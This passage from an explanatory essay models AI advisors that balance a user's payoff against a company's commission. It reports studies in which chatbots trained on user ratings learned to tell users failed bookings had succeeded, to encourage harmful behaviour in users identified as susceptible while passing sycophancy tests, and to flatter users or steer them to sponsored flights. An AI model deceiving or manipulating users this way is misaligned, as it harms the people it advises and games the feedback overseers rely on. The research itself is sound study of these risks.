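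In the simplest version of the model, the right action for the decision maker is a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the advisor knows ω. It advises her through cheap talk and wants her to choose ω + b, where b is its *bias*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it wanted.

The advisor cannot credibly report the exact value of ω. If the decision maker took the advisor's number at face value, the advisor would overstate ω by b, and if she subtracted b, the advisor would overstate it by more. In equilibrium, the advisor in effect reveals only which of a few intervals contains ω, and the decision maker chooses the middle of that interval.

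The calculation below shows how a weight on the decision maker's payoff changes this. It uses formulas set out in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which turns the model into a test for language models. The bias is 0.12 throughout, and the steps use a weight of 0.5.

**Step 1: the new bias.** Let *x* be the action minus ω. The advisor now minimises

(1 − λ)(x − b)² + λx² = (x − (1 − λ)b)² + λ(1 − λ)b²

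The last term does not depend on the action, so it does not affect what the advisor does. The advisor behaves exactly like a selfish one whose bias is (1 − λ)b. When λ is 0.5, the bias shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06.

The second step is to find the lengths of the intervals. When ω falls on the boundary between two intervals, the advisor must be indifferent between the two actions it could bring about, so its preferred action lies halfway between the intervals' midpoints. Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by four times the shrunken bias, here 0.24. Statements about high values are vaguer because the advisor has an incentive to exaggerate upward.

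**Step 3: how many intervals fit.** The lengths must add up to 1, so *N* intervals fit if 2βN(N − 1) is less than 1, where β is the shrunken bias. The first interval then has length (1 − 2βN(N − 1))/N. For β = 0.06, 2βN(N − 1) is 0.72 with three intervals and 1.44 with four, so at most three fit. Their lengths are 0.093, 0.333 and 0.573.

The fourth step is to calculate the losses. Within an interval of length ℓ, the decision maker's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and ω falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or (0.0008 + 0.0370 + 0.1885)/12 = 0.0189. The decision maker's errors average to zero, so the advisor's expected loss is larger by exactly b², where b is the original bias of 0.12. The advisor's loss is therefore 0.0189 + 0.0144 = 0.0333.

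Repeating the steps for other weights gives this table, which assumes that the two sides always use as many intervals as will fit:

| Weight λ | Shrunken bias | Interval lengths | Decision maker's loss | Advisor's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor silent | – | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.093, 0.333, 0.573 | 0.0189 | 0.0333 |
| 2/3 | 0.04 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0276 |
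| 1 | 0 | Full disclosure | 0 | 0.0144 |

Both losses fall at every step. An advisor with a weight of 1 pays no attention to its own payoff, yet its own loss is less than a third of the selfish advisor's. With a larger bias, an advisor may need some concern for the decision maker to give any useful advice. A selfish advisor can use two intervals only if its bias is below 1/4, so with a bias of 0.3 it can convey nothing. With the same bias, an advisor whose weight is above 1/6 can still use two intervals.

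Sobel and Crawford proved more general versions of these points. Under their assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the advisor learns the facts, and the decision maker does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. The second result holds only if they settle on that equilibrium. They may not, because there is always an equilibrium in which the advisor's words carry no information and the decision maker ignores them.

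Both payoffs are easier to raise together in the Crawford–Sobel model than in the shop. The advisor's and decision maker's losses differ by b² however much the advisor discloses, so informing the decision maker better helps both equally. The frontier is therefore a single point, full disclosure, which even a selfish advisor would choose if it could commit to it. The only obstacle is its inability to commit, and giving weight to the decision maker's payoff partly makes up for that.

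That both payoffs rise together depends on the bias being constant. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a lobbyist who commissions a public study for a politician. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a mixture of the right policy and a fixed target. If the preferred policy moves more than half as far as the right policy when the facts change, the best study for the lobbyist reveals everything, however extreme the target. If it moves less than half as far, the best study reveals nothing. An advisor on a flat commission is closer to the second case because its preferred action doesn't respond to the facts, so its designer should expect a trade-off like the shop's.

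### When a little concern fails or does harm

In both examples, a higher weight never made the decision maker worse off. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) shows that this does not always hold. In one of its examples, a salesperson on commission offers a value brand and a premium brand. The salesperson knows which of three possibilities is true: the value brand is as good as the premium one, the premium one is better, or neither suits the customer.

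A salesperson who doesn't care about the customer can sometimes give useful advice here. Suppose the customer always buys the value brand after one message, and after another buys the premium brand half the time and nothing otherwise. If both messages bring in the same commission on average, the salesperson has no reason to misuse either. The advice works only if the salesperson sends the second message when neither product is suitable. But a salesperson who cares a little about the customer will recommend the value brand in that case, because a useless cheap product does her less harm than an even chance of a useless expensive one. The customer can foresee this, so she can no longer rely on the value-brand message, and the advice stops working. Both are then worse off than when the salesperson didn't care.

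The example is fragile because it compares concern with an arrangement that relies on exact indifference. Barton shows that small private quirks in the salesperson's preferences would generally destroy such arrangements even without concern. His result also covers only concern too weak to change which product the salesperson would most like to sell, and he notes that stronger concern can make more informative advice possible. However, he also describes a case in which adding concern eliminates advice that could withstand such quirks.

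Slight concern for the customer can also preserve the advice. This happens when the facts and the options line up in a natural order, as with a broker who advises on how much to invest. Slight *ill will* toward the customer rules out useful advice whenever the advisor starts with a publicly known commission that doesn't depend on the facts. These results suggest that a designer should work out the particular case and be wary of token weights, which had no effect in the shop and can do harm here.

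If the company will not accept a high enough weight, the designer can also use a filter to limit what the advisor sees. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) studies such filters for choices between two options, without commitment. It proves that a filter which raises the advisor's payoff never lowers the decision maker's. An advisor whose recommendations the decision maker always follows already gets its way, so a filter can help the advisor only where she was ignoring its advice. She loses nothing by getting advice worth following.

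A second invented shop shows how both sides can gain when the advisor knows less. The shop sells 30 products worth +1 to the buyer, 40 worth −1 and 30 worth −3, and the weight is 0.4. Selling a −1 product adds 0.2 to the joint objective and selling a −3 product subtracts 0.6, so the advisor recommends the 70 products worth +1 or −1. Together these would leave the buyer 10 worse off, so the buyer refuses them all. Suppose the designer then stops the advisor from telling 15 of the −1 products apart from the −3 products. Selling that whole mixed group would lower the joint objective, so the advisor recommends only the other 55 products. The buyer accepts and gains 5, and the advisor makes 55 sales instead of none.

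Random errors in transmission can have a similar effect. Blume, Board and Kawamura found in *Noisy talk* that, in the Crawford–Sobel model with the numbers used above, a small enough chance of garbled messages can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. This can happen, for example, when a decision maker reacts less drastically to a low message because it may be an error, which makes the advisor more willing to send it. Few companies would garble their own advice on purpose, so the result has little direct use for most products, but it shows that the best-informed and clearest advisor is not always the most useful.

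These calculations all assume that the decision maker's payoffs are known, and a modest error in them can overturn the result. Suppose the products entered as −0.5 in the first shop are really worth −1.1 to the buyer. An advisor with a weight of 0.5 that relies on the wrong figure still recommends 60 products, and a buyer who accepts them loses 3 points instead of gaining 15. A buyer who knew the true values would refuse them all, and the mutual gain the designer calculated would disappear.

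## Measuring the decision maker's payoff

A company building a real advisor doesn't know what each product is worth to the buyer. It can see whether she bought the product, how long she stayed, whether she clicked a thumbs-up button and sometimes whether she returned the product. Any of these can serve as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for her payoff. An advisor trained on a proxy learns to increase it, whether or not the buyer benefits.

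### One purchase, several measures

Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has three models. Model A lacks 8K. Model B has it and costs $1,500, and model C has it and costs $1,200. The advisor can see all this, while the buyer has to ask. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots in a simulated shop of this kind and scored the buyer's result by a simple rule:

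- She gets 0 if she buys nothing.
- She gets −1 if she buys a product that lacks what she needs.
- Otherwise she gets the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

The table applies this rule to the three televisions. The ratings in it are assumptions about how a typical buyer would react.

| What the advisor does | Does she buy? | Rating at once | Rating after delivery | Score |
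|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that A has 8K | Yes | High | Low | −1 |
| Recommends B and leaves out C | Yes | High | High | 0.8 |
| Recommends C | Yes | High | High | 1 |
| Says nothing | No | – | – | 0 |

Only the score, which measures the *realised outcome*, distinguishes all four cases, and an advisor that maximised it would learn to recommend C. But Liang and colleagues could calculate the score only because they had assigned the buyer's requirement themselves. The score also does not measure anything outside that requirement, so the same advisor would recommend the cheapest 8K television even if it were likely to break within a year.

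Outside a simulation, the company learns of outcomes late, if at all, and luck affects them, as in the hotel game. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses more frequent signals instead. Its method predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, which makes it easier to notice when a model is gaming one of these signals.

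### Acceptance and engagement

Acceptance is easy to record, but it is a poor choice for a joint objective when the advisor earns a flat commission. In the hotel game, the expert's own payoff is the number of acceptances. If acceptances also stand in for the customer's payoff, the weighted sum becomes

(1 − λ) × acceptances + λ × acceptances = acceptances

whatever the weight. The designer has rebuilt the selfish expert.

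A user's acceptance of an option is weak evidence of her payoff when she depends on the advisor for the facts, but better evidence when she can judge the option herself or has learned from earlier purchases. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. This shows that the AI influenced them, but not whether they benefited.

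Engagement has a similar weakness. El and Zou, whose sales experiment made small models slightly less accurate, also trained the same models to write social media posts that simulated readers would prefer. In the version that included readers' comments, the trained Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The trained Llama's posts won 52.4% of the time, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on engagement therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

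### Ratings given at once

A rating can cover things that no formula includes, such as whether the user felt rushed. However, a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast of how well the user's decision will turn out, and she bases that forecast on beliefs that the advisor has just influenced.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, over several rounds on its conversations with simulated users. They used conversations rated thumbs-up as examples to imitate and those rated thumbs-down as examples to avoid.

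In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, giving the other 98% ordinary advice. This would barely change an average rating, or even an average measure of harm. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

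The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to stop it from encouraging harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

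Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but it can't show how common such users are or how much harm a deployed advisor would do.

Later evidence from real users supports this. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update that it found too sycophantic. It blamed the sycophancy partly on giving too much weight to short-term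 feedback, as Cheng and Reshidi note in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026).

Users do not always prefer more flattery. In experiments on real personal conflicts, Cheng et al. (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right and more eager to use it again. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with one instructed to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The two results are compatible because users may like some validation but dislike a lot of it, and because the second study used different tasks, mostly economic decisions.

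Even when users honestly report feeling better, the improvement may not last. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a chatbot that sought a relationship with users improved their mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided a relationship. The effect faded with repeated use and brought no lasting benefit to well-being.

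### When the AI also cares about accuracy

A designer might try to fix a satisfaction measure by adding accuracy to the objective. Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyse an AI with such a mixed objective in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. The AI has information that matters to the person it advises, and its objective rewards both accuracy and her *perceived* welfare, meaning how well off she believes she is. Because she would welcome some facts more than others, the AI has an incentive to tilt its message toward what she would like to believe.

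A numerical example, much simpler than their model, shows how this works. A tax cut will change economic growth by ω percentage points. The person expects no effect, give or take a standard deviation of 1, and would like the effect to be 2. The AI chooses the message *m* that minimises

0.6(*m* − ω)² + 0.4(*m* − 2)²

where the first term stands for accuracy and the second for pleasing her.

1. **The message tilts.** The best choice is *m* = 0.6ω + 0.8. If the tax cut has no effect, the AI reports 0.8.
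2. **The message responds less to the facts.** When the true effect rises by 1, the reported effect rises by only 0.6.
3. **A person who takes the message literally is misled.** She believes 0.8 when the truth is 0. Someone who would like the effect to be −2 hears −0.8, so the same fact leaves the two of them 1.6 points apart. Egorov and Sonin find that people who underestimate the AI's incentive mistake political accommodation for information, which polarises them.
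4. **A person who sees through the tilt still learns less.** She can subtract the 0.8 and allow for the weaker response. But words are imprecise, so suppose that the message reaches her with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. With a truthful AI, the variance of her remaining uncertainty would be 1/(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.20. With the tilted one it is 1/(1 + 0.36/0.25) = 0.41, about twice as much. Without advice it would be 1.

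Adding accuracy to the AI's objective has limited the distortion but not removed it. Understanding the AI's motives does not restore the lost information. Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication can help people interpret messages better while making the messages worse. Better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice.

More surprisingly, the distortion in the model matters most when people's political preferences diverge from what they already believe. The usual worry about echo chambers is that advice would be most distorted for people whose preferences and beliefs match. The example suggests why the model differs, since the tilt the person expects on average is 0.4 × (2 − the effect she expects), which is zero if she already expects an effect of 2.

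Egorov and Sonin use the model to show that separately varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs can reveal how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even when nobody can vary the facts themselves. In the example, changing the stated preference from −2 to 2 moves the answer by 1.6, or 0.4 per point, which leaves a weight of 0.6 on the truth. *AI Pandering* provides some evidence that real chatbots adapt to users' politics, most strongly for extreme personas.

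Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people see through a chatbot's tilt toward their own views. They had 1,500 participants make decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than people who faced the same decisions without a chat. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

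Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it. In their simple model, such users decode the message fully, so the amount of sycophancy makes no difference to them. In Egorov and Sonin's model, sophisticated users still lose information. The experiment doesn't settle which is right, because the more sycophantic chatbot did less to bring people closer together but also flattered them more than they were used to. Warning users may not be enough to make them sophisticated. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that telling people a system is sycophantic changes their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence on them.

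### Ratings given after the result

Liang and colleagues tried to correct ratings by delaying them. In their simulated shop, a language model plays the buyer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The evaluator judges the chatbot only after a simulation shows whether the product meets the buyer's requirement. Falsely claiming that a television has 8K raises the buyer's expectations but doesn't change the simulated result.

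When the researchers trained chatbots on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the buyer's true score fell below zero. When they trained chatbots on hindsight ratings instead, both measures rose. They then tested the two kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who were given requirements and chose from prepared questions. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

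| Chatbot's training | Rating at once (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | True score | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet people advised by the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when the product has a hidden feature that the buyer soon discovers.

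An advisor trained on hindsight feedback learns to be honest about whatever the user will find out. The buyers in this study learned whether the product met their requirement but not whether a cheaper one would have too, so training an advisor on their ratings would do little to make it mention television C. In another version that Liang and colleagues trained, the evaluator got the full set of information, but few real buyers ever do.

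Ratings made in hindsight also fail if the user never discovers the mistake. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI, and often regretted it immediately. Other users acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed, and most still believed them afterward. A later rating would probably reveal the first kind of harm but not the second.

Users also choose which advice to check. Cheng and Reshidi model a company that wants to hide that its AI is less reliable on some topic than advertised, and that gets no reward when the AI agrees with the user. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best when the AI exaggerates, because a more reliable source would give bolder answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best when the AI moves some answers toward what users already believe, because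 those answers get less scrutiny. Truthful reporting is never optimal in this model, whatever the pattern of checking. A company that collects hindsight ratings would therefore do better to follow up on randomly chosen cases than to wait for complaints.

### Reduction in decision error

Another approach is to measure how much the advisor's information improves the decision. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the *value of information* for a case *x* as

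VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

where *r*₀ is the person's expected loss when she decides without the information and *r*₁ is her expected loss when she has it. If people misjudge a certain kind of email 30% of the time on their own and 20% of the time with an AI's verdict, the value is 0.10. If the verdict raises their errors to 35%, the value is −0.05 and the advisor should keep quiet. When the advisor can disclose information in only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to choose those with the highest positive values.

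Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore estimated the losses with and without it from different people who judged the same cases. The resulting policy suits an average person but may be wrong for a particular one.

The first tests of selective advice used recorded decisions. When people had to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, showing them an AI's verdict every time lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it selectively, in at most 30% of cases, raised accuracy to about 81%. On a set of blurred images, accuracy was 77% without the AI's suggestions, 85% with all of them and 86% with the best selective policy.

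Two studies with 545 new participants then compared the policy with people's own judgement of when they needed help. On the images, participants were right 80% of the time when the policy decided whether they got help and 77% when they decided for themselves. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which did not differ significantly. Participants followed the AI's verdict on emails 85% of the time when it appeared unasked and 96% when they had requested it, which may explain why the policy had no advantage there. Neither study included a group that got no help or a group that got help with every item, so they do not measure how much disclosure itself helped these participants.

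An advisor trained on this measure would learn to share information when it improves decisions and withhold it when people would misuse it. That makes the measure harder to game than a rating, but it requires a correct answer for every training case, so it suits fraud detection better than choosing a holiday. The experiments counted all errors equally, although trusting a fraudulent email usually does more harm than discarding a real one. The measure can also justify withholding true information from people for their own good, which a company with something to sell could easily abuse.

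### Better than what?

Whether advice helped someone depends on what it is compared with. When the shop's advisor recommends 60 products, the buyer gains 15. That is 15 more than she would gain if the advisor said nothing, 15 less than with full disclosure, and 80 more than if the advisor persuaded her to buy everything.

In a weighted sum, subtracting a fixed baseline from the buyer's payoff doesn't change which advice is best. The baseline matters if the designer requires the buyer to do better than it, or uses it to scale the two payoffs against each other. The buyer's payoff without advice is the natural minimum, but the company has to measure it, for example by withholding advice from a random group. Comparing the buyer's payoff with the payoff under full disclosure shows how much the advisor is holding back, but full disclosure doesn't always give the buyer the highest possible payoff,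 as the emails show.

The same advisor can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left opposing views further apart than the ordinary one did, but not significantly further apart than no chat did. The choice of measure also matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donations did not differ among the three groups.

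### Advice that changes what the person wants

All these measures become ambiguous when advice changes the standard by which the user judges the result. Suppose the advisor convinces the television buyer that she doesn't need 8K, and she is happy with model A. She scores −1 by her original requirement but may score 1 by her new one. Using the original requirement penalises an advisor that correctly explains that she would never notice the difference at her viewing distance, but using the new one rewards an advisor for talking her out of wanting whatever the shop doesn't stock.

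Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI could distort someone's decision about whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It could give her false information about the forest, or it could leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, which they call an inauthentic value judgement. They found no confirmed cases of the second kind in their data, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm during the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may not see any harm.

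A designer can at least record what the user wants before the advice and ask her again some time afterwards. If the advisor does well by both answers, the change in what she wants does not affect how the advisor is judged. If it does well only by the later answer, the designer has to find out what changed her mind. There is more reason to accept the later answer if she was persuaded by a fact she can check, such as one about viewing distance, than if the advisor kept insisting that an 8K screen is a waste of money.

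## Choosing the formula that combines the two payoffs

A designer who has found a good measure of the buyer's payoff still has to decide how much of that payoff the advisor may sacrifice to raise its own. If the advisor in the shop with 100 products must keep to its disclosure rule, the formula that combines the two payoffs in its objective determines which point it reaches on the frontier between full disclosure and the selfish outcome.

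### Five formulas in the shop

Let A be the advisor's payoff and B the buyer's. Both are 0 if the advisor stays silent.

- An *equally weighted sum* maximises A + B.
- A *floor* maximises A on condition that B is at least a set amount, here 20.
- The *Nash product* multiplies the two sides' gains over silence, here A × B, and maximises the result.
- *Max-min* maximises whichever payoff is smaller.
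- A *user-first* rule maximises B and uses A only to choose between options that are equally good for the buyer.

Under all five formulas, the advisor recommends the 30 good products. The formulas differ in how many of the products worth −0.5 it adds. If it adds *k* of them, A is 30 + *k* and B is 30 − 0.5*k*.

The sum is then 60 + 0.5*k*, so the advisor adds all 30. It leaves out the −2 products because each would lower the sum by 1. With the floor, it can add 20, which brings the buyer's payoff down to 20. The product of the two payoffs is (30 + *k*)(30 − 0.5*k*) = 900 + 15*k* − 0.5*k*², which peaks when *k* is 15. Under max-min and user-first, the advisor adds none, because each addition lowers the buyer's payoff, which is the smaller one as soon as *k* is above 0.

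| Formula | Advisor's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 60 | 15 |
| Floor of 20 for the buyer | 50 | 20 |
| Nash product | 45 | 22.5 |
| Max-min | 30 | 30 |
| User-first | 30 | 30 |

### Why a weighted sum jumps between corners

Each −0.5 product changes a weighted sum by the same amount, so as the weight passes 2/3, the advisor switches from recommending all 30 to recommending none, moving from one corner of the frontier to the next. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* identifies this kind of sensitivity to the weights as a problem in training language models on several goals.

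The Nash product has no such jump because it depends on percentage changes in the two payoffs. Adding the first −0.5 product raises the advisor's payoff by 3.3% and lowers the buyer's by 1.7%. Adding the sixteenth would raise the advisor's by 2.2% and lower the buyer's by 2.2%, so it would not increase the Nash product.

The designer can choose any point on the frontier by setting a floor on the buyer's payoff. A floor of 0 gives the selfish outcome and a floor of 30 gives full disclosure. In training, the floor can be implemented as a weighted sum in which the weight on the buyer's payoff rises when that payoff is too low and falls when it is higher than necessary. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists this method, called Lagrangian relaxation, among the usual ways to combine several rewards, alongside fixed weights. In the shop, the weight would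 hover around 2/3, and the floor would determine how many of the −0.5 products the advisor recommends.

A weighted sum can also miss a compromise. Suppose a company has trained three advisors, with payoffs of (30, 30), (44, 22) and (60, 15). The second has the highest product, 968 against 900 for each of the others, but no weight gives it the highest sum, because it lies just below the straight line between the other two. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this as a basic limit of fixed weights, which cannot reach the parts of a frontier that curve inward. *ParetoHqD* (2025) notes that when the whole frontier curves inward, only its endpoints can have the highest weighted sum.

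The company could get around this by assigning half its customers to the first advisor and half to the third. The company's payoff would average 45 and the customers' 22.5, both higher than with the middle advisor. But half the customers would get advice worth 15 to them, while the rest would get advice worth 30.

### The same formula in different units

If the advisor earns 0.1 per purchase instead of 1, the equally weighted sum selects full disclosure instead of 60 recommendations, because a −0.5 product now adds only 0.1 to the advisor's payoff while taking 0.5 from the buyer's. The Nash product still selects 45 recommendations, since dividing every value of A by ten divides every Nash product by ten and doesn't change which is largest. The selections under the floor and the user-first rule don't change either.

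Max-min instead shifts in the advisor's favour. The advisor's payoff is now the smaller one, so the formula has the advisor sell more, including about four of the −2 products, until both payoffs are equal at 6.4. A company could therefore make max-min more favourable to itself just by stating its revenue in thousands of dollars.

The Nash product's advice stays the same when the company's payoff is rescaled, which is right if the company has only switched units. But if both payoffs are in dollars and the commission really has fallen to 10 cents, maximizing the Nash product still costs the buyer $7.50 to earn the company an extra $1.50. An equally weighted sum would avoid that $6 net loss.

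The question of units arises in research on language models. Wu and colleagues, who tested chatbots as flight-booking assistants, describe a model's choices with a weighted sum. They measure the traveller's cost as a share of her wealth and the company's commission in dollars. If a sponsored flight costs $900 and pays a 10% commission, and an equivalent flight costs $500 and pays none, a traveller with $4,000 would spend an extra 0.1 of her wealth on the sponsored flight. With equal weights, the sponsored flight's net advantage is 90 − 0.1, so the sum favours it. If both terms are in dollars, the difference is 90 − 400, so the sum favours the cheaper flight.

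Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the weights from each model's behaviour, but a designer who just writes "weigh both equally" still faces it. When the researchers gave models an instruction of this kind, many recommended the sponsored flight more often than when told to favour the customer and less often than when told to favour the company. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost every instruction, often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it less often whichever side the instruction favoured. Telling a model to balance two interests is therefore a poor substitute for giving it an objective with stated units and weights.

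### Who benefits from a better shop, or a worse alternative

A floor protects the buyer when the stock gets worse but gives her no share of the gain when it improves. Suppose ten of the −0.5 products improve to +1. With a floor of 20, the buyer still gets 20, while the advisor's payoff rises from 50 to 65 because it can now recommend five of the −2 products without taking her below the floor. Maximizing the Nash product would give the advisor 60 and the buyer 30.

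The Nash product has a different weakness, which comes from its origin in bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that it is the only formula that meets a few conditions, including efficiency, equal treatment of sides in equal positions and independence of units. *Information Bargaining* applies it to persuasion. The decision maker can always ignore the advisor, so the payoffs from doing so are what the two sides get if they fail to agree.

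The fallback point affects the result. If the buyer could gain 10 by using a free review site instead, the Nash product would give her 27.5 and the advisor 35. If she would otherwise lose 10 at a worse shop, it would give her 17.5 and the advisor 55. People with the fewest alternatives get the worst advice. That is a reasonable prediction about bargaining but a doubtful principle for an advisor that people depend on. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a later formula that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, also depends on the fallback. In the original shop it gives the advisor 47.6 and the buyer 21.2, about 71% of each side's maximum.

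Few users can bargain with an AI company. In *Information Bargaining*, instances of OpenAI's o3 model, instructed to be rational and self-interested, negotiated over disclosure rules. When one side always made the offer, it got 0.66 of a possible 0.67 points. When the sides took turns, the one whose offer was accepted averaged 0.49. A designer who adopts the Nash product therefore gives users a bargaining position they wouldn't have on their own.

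The same paper describes how a decision maker could gain such a position by announcing in advance that she will ignore any disclosure rule that gives her less than the advisor. In the shop, only full disclosure would satisfy her. The threat works only if she can calculate both payoffs and the company believes she will carry it out.

### When an average hides a minority

The figures so far treat the buyer as one person. A real advisor serves many, and a formula based on their average payoff can hide serious losses to some of them. Suppose the 30 products worth −0.5 on average are skin creams. Nine buyers in ten get what they pay for, a value of 0, and the tenth has a bad reaction and loses 5 on each cream.

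Under the equally weighted sum, the advisor recommends all 30. Nine buyers in ten end up with a payoff of 30, and the tenth, who is sensitive, ends up with 30 − 150 = −120. The average is still 15, so the advice would look beneficial in the company's records. A floor of 20 on the average reduces the sensitive buyers' loss to 70, and the Nash product reduces it to 45, but neither eliminates it.

A *per-user floor* requires that every buyer, or every identifiable group of buyers, get at least a set payoff. If the floor is 0 and the advisor cannot tell who is sensitive, it can recommend at most six of the creams, since 30 − 6 × 5 = 0. The advisor's payoff drops to 36, and the average buyer gets 27.

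If the advisor can identify the sensitive buyers, it can omit the creams for those buyers only. Its average payoff is then 57, and every buyer gets 30. But an advisor could use the same information to exploit people, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did with their most susceptible users.

Averages hide differences in current models too. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64% of the time to travellers with signs of high social status and 49% of the time to those with signs of low status. This gap may not reflect concern for poorer travellers, who would miss the money more, because some models also recommended the flight to poorer travellers who could not afford either option. Grok-4.1 Fast did so 93% of the time.

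### The objection to any balance

Some critics would reject every formula here except user-first. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company running an AI assistant can be a *fiduciary*, a party such as a trustee who must act in another person's interest. The argument has four steps:

1. A fiduciary duty arises when one party undertakes to act for another, who reasonably relies on this and can't easily protect herself.
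2. A company gives such an undertaking when it designs an assistant to seem attentive to the user's interests and to invite her reliance. Terms of service that deny the undertaking do not cancel it.
3. The duty of loyalty then forbids the company to put its own interests above hers.
4. Judgement under a conflict of interest breaches that duty even if nobody comes to harm. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds.

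By this argument, the Nash product is unacceptable in the shop example. The advisor makes 15 of its 45 recommendations because of the commission. The buyer is still 22.5 better off than she would be without advice, but the test of loyalty is how the advice compares with what the advisor could have done for her.

Lange holds that a company must eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must either neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the teams that pursue revenue from those that train the assistant, or give up the activity. Lange argues that neutralising is harder than in ordinary financial advice because an assistant's commercial metrics are closely tied to what its training optimises. In a joint objective, the two can't be separated because the company's payoff is a term in the formula.

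It is unclear how strict this standard is. Lange also writes that loyalty requires that commercial interest "not subordinate user interest, and not that it be ...". On that reading, an advisor choosing between two equally good vacuum cleaners may pick the one that pays a commission, as the user-first rule allows. The trustee example suggests that this is not allowed. On either reading, the advisor cannot recommend a −0.5 product.

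The argument also applies less well to a shopping tool that someone uses once than to an assistant she has used for months. Some legal scholars regard fiduciary duties as default terms of a contract, which informed people may change. On their view, a user could agree to somewhat biased advice in return for a free service. Lange acknowledges this view but does not try to settle the dispute.

### Advertising that pays for the service

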